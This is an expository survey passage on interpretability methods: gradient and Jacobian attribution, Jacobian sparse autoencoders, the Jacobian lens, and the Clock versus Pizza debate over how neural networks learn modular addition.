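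The one-step version fails on the carry network. At a sum of 15, the gradient and curvature are both zero, so the corrected estimate is still zero. Zhang and Wang's guarantees assume a smooth score, which rules out the kinks of a ReLU. Splitting the change into steps could help, but only if one of them starts where the gradient is nonzero.

### When two ablations interact

Adding up gradient estimates for several units assumes that their effects are independent. To measure how far two ablations depart from this, let *G*(*t*₁, *t*₂) be the score when we remove a fraction *t*₁ of one unit's contribution and *t*₂ of the other's. The interaction is

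*G*(1, 1) − *G*(1, 0) − *G*(0, 1) + *G*(0, 0)

For the OR above, this is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, because removing both copies does damage that neither removal does alone. For the AND, it is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1, because either removal alone already does all the damage.

Khemais studies this quantity for ablations in different layers, where removing an earlier component changes the input to a later one. For a smooth network, it equals the double integral of ∂²*G*/∂*t*₁∂*t*₂ over *t*₁ and *t*₂ from 0 to 1. A gradient at a single input is not enough to calculate it, because the integral depends on how one unit's derivative changes as the other is removed.

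To bound the interaction without running the ablations, we would need to know how much the layers in between can amplify a change. Khemais derives a bound for a single attention head from the derivative given earlier. This bound held at all 12 places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, but it was 12 to 111 times the measured response. A version that needs only the model's weights was typically about 170,000 times too large. Khemais doesn't chain these bounds across layers, which would multiply the overestimates. So although the formula for the interaction is exact, the bound is far too loose to show that two distant ablations are independent.

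Khemais searched for circuits in the same model, using five versions of a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name, and could measure an interaction between layers in three of them. This suggests that such interactions are common enough to matter, although five examples are very few.

### Gradient methods on arithmetic

Poor estimates for individual units may still be good enough to find a circuit, since this only requires ranking the right units near the top. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this on four tasks. One is arithmetic, with about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions on numbers of up to two digits, each phrased in one of six ways.

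A method ranks the model's components or connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100% as the circuit. At each size, it patches everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual question and measures faithfulness. A large area under the resulting curve shows that the method finds whatever helps the model answer correctly. A small area between the curve and 1 shows that the circuits stay close to the model's normal behaviour. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 therefore does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

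Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which parts to switch off were among the best approaches overall. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later reported the best attribution results on this benchmark with a gradient-based variant called RelP. Before the backward pass, RelP treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the gates inside neurons as constants, so the network becomes linear around the current input. It needs one backward pass, compared with the ten used for integrated gradients in that study.

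The overall ranking combines arithmetic with tasks such as science questions, and not every model tested can add. Llama-3.1-8B answered 96% of the addition questions correctly, Qwen-2.5 0.5B 37%, and GPT-2 small none. Rai and colleagues provide more direct evidence for addition, having used a gradient ranking to find their highly faithful addition circuit in Llama.

These are all keep-only tests, which a circuit can pass even if it leaves out a redundant copy. Good benchmark results therefore justify using gradients to propose an arithmetic circuit, but showing that the model needs that circuit still requires a knockout test.

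### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

The methods so far score units against one chosen task. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Jacobians to choose the units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a list of many thousands. Farnik and colleagues train one on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and encourage each output feature to depend on only a few input features.

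Their loss is

loss = error in rebuilding the input + error in rebuilding the output + (λ/*k*²) Σ|*J*ᵢⱼ|

where *J* is the Jacobian of the output features with respect to the input features, and *k* is the number of features active at a time. The last term pushes most of these derivatives towards zero. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. But only 32 features are active on each side, which leaves 1,024 entries that matter, and a formula derived by hand makes them cheap to compute. Training the pair took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 for one ordinary autoencoder.

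The resulting Jacobians had far fewer large entries than those from ordinary autoencoders, and the features reconstructed the activations almost as well. The improvement was much smaller in a transformer with random weights, so the method seems to detect structure that the model learned.

A large change to an input can have a large effect even when the derivative is near zero. Farnik and colleagues tested for this by subtracting 1 from an active input feature, whose typical value was about 2.5, and comparing the change in an output feature with the derivative. The two nearly matched in 97.7% of cases.

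This is good evidence that the Jacobian predicts the effect of changing one feature at a time, but weaker evidence about features that act together. If an output feature were the product of two input features, it would pass the test perfectly, because a product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed. Yet the derivative with respect to one factor would depend entirely on the value of the other. The Fourier algorithm for modular addition relies on such products. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, so it cannot yet trace an arithmetic circuit through attention and several layers.

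### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns a vector from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the vector disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they compute one matrix:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,*t*′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,*t*

Here **h**_ℓ,*t* is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and **h**_final,*t*′ is the stream at the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they apply

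lens(**h**) = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*J*_ℓ**h**))

where *W*_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The older logit lens is the special case in which *J*_ℓ is the identity matrix, as if the later layers did nothing.

A Jacobian from one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and how the model is using the concept in that prompt. The analysis averages Jacobians across prompts to keep the general tendency. This discards most of the rest, including the details that would show how the model handles a particular prompt.

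The arithmetic example uses the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in Claude Opus 4.5. At the last token, 21 reaches the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the model. The next intermediate result, 42, follows about 8% later, and the answer, 49, comes first only in the final layers. The same depths mattered causally in activation patching, so the evidence in this case does not rest on the lens alone.

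To test whether a model uses what the lens reads, the researchers swap one concept for another. Each token has a direction in the residual stream, given by a row of *W*_U*J*_ℓ. Let *V* be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for the old and new concepts. Then

**c** = *V*⁺**h**, **h**_new = **h** + *V*(swap(**c**) − **c**)

The pseudoinverse of *V*, written *V*⁺, gives the activation's two coordinates along these directions. The patch swaps the coordinates and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to both directions unchanged. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps gave the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

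Swaps worked poorly for number words, which matters for studying arithmetic this way. The model may handle small numbers outside the directions the lens finds, or it may represent them in directions that don't match their tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* doesn't rule out either possibility.

An experiment on line lengths shows that a failed swap is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a number. The researchers swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 65 instead of 46. But when it continued the text, it broke the line at the same place as before, although it had to track the length to do so.

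The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. A result such as 42 may have its own token, but "a carry out of the tens column" may not, even if the model computes that carry.

### What averaging keeps

It is not obvious why an average of Jacobians should be informative. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the average as the best linear approximation to the later layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that this argument depends on activations being normally distributed, while those in transformers include extreme values. They also point out that the average need not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged.

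Their own account starts from a direction **v** of length 1 and splits the size of the averaged response into three factors:

‖*J***v**‖ = *a*(**v**) × ρ_τ(**v**) × ρ_c(**v**)

The factor *a* is the average size of the response on individual prompts and tokens. The other two factors, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ is high if the response is similar across later tokens, and ρ_c is high if it is similar across contexts. The lens therefore favours directions with strong and consistent effects. In four open models, the directions the lens ranked highest also scored highest on all three factors. None of the factors depends on how much a direction varies in normal use, which fits the finding that the lens accounts for less than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations.

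Averaging the Jacobian can hide the inputs to an addition. In the Fourier algorithm, the only part of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) that depends on cos(*wa*) is the product cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), so the derivative with respect to cos(*wa*) is cos(*wb*). This is positive for some values of *b* and negative for others, and it averages exactly zero over all 113 values. An averaged Jacobian would therefore show no effect from the first number, even though the answer depends on it. The derivative of each logit with respect to cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) is the same for every sum, so averaging leaves it unchanged. For this algorithm, a lens could find the sum but not the two numbers before they are added.

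### Variables and computations

Critics of the lens object more generally that it shows which variables a model holds but not how the model computes them. The list 21, 42, 49 fits a model that works through the brackets step by step, but we can't tell from it whether the model got 21 from sines and cosines, from a lookup table or from separate circuits for each digit.

One reply is that a Jacobian can capture the whole computation if we don't average it. For a ReLU network with no constant terms (biases), the output at any input is exactly

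*f*(**x**) = *J*(**x**)**x**

Each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or blocks it. Once we know which ones pass their input through for a given **x**, the rest of the network is a product of matrices, and that product is the Jacobian. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes, researchers have extended the idea to language models with a "detached" Jacobian, which treats the nonlinear factors as constants, much as RelP does. The detached Jacobian reproduces the output exactly at the current input, but it isn't the true derivative, because a small change to the input would also change those factors.

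An exact reconstruction can still be a poor explanation. The carry network has biases, since it computes ReLU(*s* − 9) − ReLU(*s* − 10), but we can treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. At a sum of 15, the derivative of *c* with respect to *s* is 1 − 1 = 0, and with respect to the constant it is −9 + 10 = 1. The formula then gives

*c* = 0 × 15 + 1 × 1 = 1

The result is correct, but it attributes the carry entirely to the constant. The algorithm shows up in how the Jacobian changes between inputs, so to see that the digits matter, we have to compare this Jacobian with the one at a sum of 5, where both derivatives are zero.

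## Gradients and the algorithm behind modular addition

Ablating frequencies showed which waves Nanda and colleagues' modular addition model depends on, and the output weights showed how it turns waves of *a* + *b* into logits. Neither result showed how the model gets waves of *a* + *b* from separate waves of *a* and *b*. A network could multiply the waves, as the trigonometric identities suggest, or add them and use its neurons to compute waves of *a* + *b* from the sum. Removing a frequency breaks both procedures, so frequency ablation can't distinguish them.

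Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used derivatives to tell such procedures apart. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary trainable attention and some with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight. Both kinds of model answered every question correctly and arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model nevertheless use different algorithms, which they called the Clock (trainable attention) and the Pizza (constant attention).

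### The Clock and the Pizza

The Clock is the Fourier algorithm, with the attention layer doing the multiplication. For a frequency with angle *w* per step, it gives candidate answer *c* the logit

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8 o'clock, directly opposite. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the line from 2 to 8. Doubling the angle takes both ends of this line to 4 o'clock, the correct answer.

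The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

and after the doubling, the logit is

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Because of the extra factor, the Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 5 + 11 and 4 + 10 have different answers, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the factor is zero and the algorithm can't tell them apart. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

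Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain how ReLU neurons double the angle. Each neuron receives a wave in half the angle, shifted by some phase φ, and sets its negative part to zero. Cutting off the negative part adds a component at twice the frequency. The neuron then writes to the logits with a phase of 2φ. If the phases are evenly spread, the unwanted components cancel and the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

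∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with φ running from −π to π

In the model they studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phase in simpler networks that receive only the sum of the two embeddings.

### Gradient symmetricity

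Zhong and colleagues' first measure compares how a logit responds to small changes in each embedding. Let *Q* be the logit of *c* for the inputs *a* and *b*, and let **E**ₐ and **E**_b be their embeddings. Then

gradient symmetricity = average over triples (*a*, *b*, *c*) of the cosine similarity between ∂*Q*/∂**E**ₐ and ∂*Q*/∂**E**_b

A score of 1 means the two gradients always point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated on average.

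We can work out what a pure Clock should score. Take one frequency and write the embeddings as **E**ₐ = (*x*ₐ, *y*ₐ) = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), and likewise for *b*. The Clock's logit is

*Q* = (*x*ₐ*x*_b − *y*ₐ*y*_b) cos *wc* + (*x*ₐ*y*_b + *y*ₐ*x*_b) sin *wc*

Differentiating gives

∂*Q*/∂**E**ₐ = (cos *w*(*c* − *b*), sin *w*(*c* − *b*))

∂*Q*/∂**E**_b = (cos *w*(*c* − *a*), sin *w*(*c* − *a*))

Both vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is *w*(*a* − *b*), so their cosine similarity is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)). For any fixed *a*, this averages exactly zero over all 59 values of *b*. With several frequencies in separate planes, the similarity is a weighted average of such cosines, so it also averages zero.

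The Pizza algorithm uses the embeddings only through their sum. If *Q* = *G*(**E**ₐ + **E**_b) for any function *G*, the same small change to either embedding has the same effect on the sum, so the two gradients are identical and the score is exactly 1.

### Distance irrelevance

Their other measure uses no derivatives. It asks whether the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers:

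distance irrelevance = average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same *a* − *b* / spread of the correct logits over all pairs

Spread here means standard deviation. In a pure Pizza, the correct logit depends only on *a* − *b*, so the score is 0. A pure Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, which makes the score 0/0. A real Clock is imperfect, so its correct logits do vary, and a high score shows only that this variation has little to do with *a* − *b*.

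| | Pure Clock | Trainable attention | Constant attention | Pure Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0 | 33.36% | 99.37% | 100% |
| Distance irrelevance | undefined | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0 |

### How much the architecture decides

The 99.37% looks like strong evidence for the Pizza, but it follows almost entirely from the design of the network. With constant attention, and leaving out position information, the MLP receives

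**E**_b + *M*(**E**ₐ + **E**_b)

where the matrix *M* combines the fixed transformations of all the heads. The separate **E**_b comes from the skip connection, because the model gives its answer at the second number. Without that term, the score would be exactly 1 whatever the network had learned. The measurement therefore shows that the skip connection has little influence, but not what the network does with the sum.

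Many algorithms could use the same sum. With an odd modulus, the midpoint of two points on a circle determines which two points they are, so a large enough MLP could look up every answer in a memorised table. This MLP could produce exactly the Clock's logits, and its gradient symmetricity would be 1 whether or not it did.

The 33.36% figure is more informative because a model with trainable attention can produce either result. Zhong and colleagues averaged over 100 random triples. For a pure one-frequency Clock, an average over that many triples should usually fall within about 0.14 of zero, so sampling error is unlikely to explain 0.33. The model is neither a pure Clock nor a function of the summed embeddings alone.

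A low score also doesn't prove that attention multiplies the two numbers. The gradients can point in different directions if several heads weight the numbers differently, if the skip connection contributes, or if the attention weights change with the embeddings, and only the last of these involves attention multiplying information from one number by information from the other. If a single head gave the numbers unequal but fixed weights and the skip connection contributed nothing, the gradients would differ in length but not in direction.

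Zhong and colleagues studied the transition between the two algorithms by mixing constant and trainable attention in varying proportions. Models with more trainable attention tended towards the Clock on both measures, and wider models needed more of it to switch. Part of this trend follows from the architecture, because gradient symmetricity has to approach 1 when attention is constant and the skip connection is weak. The architecture does not force distance irrelevance to change in the same way, so that measure is better evidence of a change in the computation.

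After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues trained one model that avoids the problem, a transformer of width 1,024 with ordinary attention. It had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. It could have treated the numbers asymmetrically but didn't, so its gradients are evidence of something it learned.

### Circle isolation

Zhong and colleagues also ran a test they call circle isolation. They kept only two principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and left the rest of the network intact. In both models, each pair of components they kept formed a circle, which corresponds to one frequency.

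With constant attention, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. As predicted for the Pizza algorithm, accuracy with one circle fell to zero for certain values of *a* − *b*. With trainable attention, accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*, and three circles gave 100%.

This pattern of errors is better evidence than the accuracy figures. Losing frequencies should lower accuracy under either algorithm, but only the Pizza algorithm should fail on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The test still can't show how the neurons handle the midpoint.

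The constant-attention model also contains three smaller circles at twice the frequencies of the main ones. Each contributes roughly

−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* belongs to the main circle. When the two numbers are opposite on that circle, the first factor is +1, so the smaller circle supports the right answer exactly where the Pizza fails. Removing these circles from the finished model lowers accuracy only to 99.7%. They seem to matter more early in training.

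### When the wrong formula fits

With one circle isolated, we can compare the constant-attention model's logits with each formula. Zhong and colleagues did this for all 205,379 combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*:

| Circle | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 2 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Pizza formula clearly fits the logits better, but the Clock formula's 75% would look like a reasonable fit if nobody had thought of the alternative. The formulas share the factor cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), and the factor that distinguishes them is never negative. Even logits that followed the Pizza formula perfectly would have a squared correlation of 8/π², or 81%, with the Clock formula.

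In a complete model, the wrong formula can fit better. Yip and colleagues trained transformers with constant attention and compared the full logits of one with both formulas, without isolating a circle. The Clock formula had an *R*² of 0.98 and the Pizza formula only 0.86. Yet attention in this model can't multiply the two numbers, which the Clock algorithm requires. The model gives its answer at an equals sign, so the skip connection carries neither number and the MLP receives only their sum.

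Yip and colleagues trace the discrepancy to weaker waves in the neurons' inputs, at twice each neuron's main frequency. These waves add a correction of the same form as the smaller circles. If we add this correction to the Pizza formula with a weight of 0.36, the factor that multiplies cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) stays between 0.36 and 0.71 instead of ranging from 0 to 1. For such logits, the Clock formula would have an *R*² of 0.98 and the Pizza formula 0.87, almost exactly what Yip and colleagues measured.

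A formula can describe the logits well without describing how the network produces them. Gradients can help here because they also depend on how the network responds to embeddings between those of actual numbers. Two networks can give identical logits on all 3,481 input pairs and still have different gradients.

### Do trained networks use the Clock?

Two papers from 2025 dispute that trainable attention leads to a different algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined what the first layer of neurons receives before the ReLU. For both kinds of attention, a simple sum fitted well:

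neuron input ≈ cos(*wa* + φ_L) + cos(*wb* + φ_R)

McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with fits whose inputs are sums of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, with no product of the two. In the Clock algorithm, attention would compute such products before the neurons. With the replacements, the networks kept 100% accuracy across much of a wide range of training settings. This works like an ablation of the products, because a network that relied on attention to compute them should break when its neurons' inputs are replaced with plain sums.

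It contradicts the idea that attention has already done the multiplication. It is still consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that products of sines and cosines describe the neurons' activations, because the ReLU can create those products.

McCracken and colleagues still allowed that the Clock and the Pizza could be different ways to carry out one general strategy, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and the frequencies together determine it. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock does not arise in practice.

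Their argument starts from the two phases in the formula above. If φ_L and φ_R are equal in every neuron, the neurons depend only on the sum of the embeddings, as in the Pizza, but if the phases are independent, the neurons keep the two numbers separate. A theorem rules out the Clock under these conditions, but it adds little by itself because the assumed formula already contains no products, so the argument depends on whether real neurons fit the formula.

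The most direct evidence comes from two models, one of each type, that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the neurons for one frequency in each model and found that two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs. Plotted in those two dimensions, the inputs to both models' neurons formed a filled disc, as expected from adding the embeddings, whereas a Clock would have produced points on the edge of a circle.

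They then trained 703 networks of each of four types: constant attention, trainable attention, an MLP that receives the sum of the embeddings, and an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side. For every neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair has *a* = *b*. The pairs clustered around *a* = *b* in the first three types but not in the fourth. The distributions for constant and trainable attention were very similar, though not identical.

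### Re-testing the gradient measure

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated gradient symmetricity, using all 205,379 triples instead of 100. They compared the network types by maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

| Network types compared | Most activating pair | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
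| Constant attention and summed embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Trainable attention and summed embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Trainable attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The two kinds of attention are the closest pair in every column. The paper therefore calls the distance between them small, but its table labels the 0.775 for gradient symmetricity a "very strong difference". The gradients differ systematically between the two kinds, but the scores overlap, so neither measure classifies every network correctly.

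The discrepancy does not reliably measure how far apart two typical scores are. Every network that receives only summed embeddings has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1, so another group of networks can score just below 1 and still not overlap with them. This may be why constant attention has a larger discrepancy from summed embeddings than trainable attention does, although the paper describes constant attention's scores as closer. An appendix concludes that both attention models are "far from vector addition", while the main text argues that they are nearly the same as a network that adds the embeddings.

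The side-by-side networks have no attention, yet their gradient symmetricity is low. A low score can therefore come from neurons with unequal phases and is not specific to the Clock.

The similar representations and the different gradients may both be real. The representation describes what neurons receive for actual pairs of numbers, while the gradient describes how the output would change if an embedding moved slightly from its usual position. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the trainable-attention models contain a term in *a* + *b* before the ReLU, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. A network that mostly adds the embeddings, with a little multiplication, would fit both results, and it would fit a gradient symmetricity between 0 and 1 better than either pure algorithm does.

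Their networks differ from the originals in training settings and number of neurons, so they don't rule out a Clock forming. But the disc in Zhong and colleagues' own trainable-attention model is hard to explain if that model is a Clock.

### Later evidence

Later work on transformers mostly supports the rejoinder. In Exoo and colleagues' model, trainable attention passes the sum of the two transformed numbers to the MLP, and the inputs to the neurons closely match a cosine in one number plus a cosine in the other. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* reports that transformers with layer normalisation and fixed, uniform attention reached 100% test accuracy on addition modulo 113 with every random seed. Modular addition therefore doesn't require attention to multiply, although this result can't show what trainable attention does.

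*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) provides a possible counterexample in a diffusion model that receives images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum. The model's attention layers contain separate waves for the two numbers, and products of those waves are present in the next block before its nonlinear function. This resembles the Clock more closely than anything McCracken and colleagues found in the first layer of their transformers.

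Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) and *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) still describe the Clock and the Pizza as different mechanisms, though the first also cites the attempt to unify them. The second shows that a single neuron trained on modular addition does not necessarily end up with a single frequency. Researchers therefore have to check the one-frequency formula for neurons in each network, because it does not follow from the task.

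Researchers could test the disagreement more directly by ablating the attention weights in a trained model with ordinary attention, fixing each head's weights at their averages over all pairs. This should remove most of the model's ability to add if attention multiplies the two numbers, but it should hardly change accuracy if attention mainly delivers their sum to the MLP.
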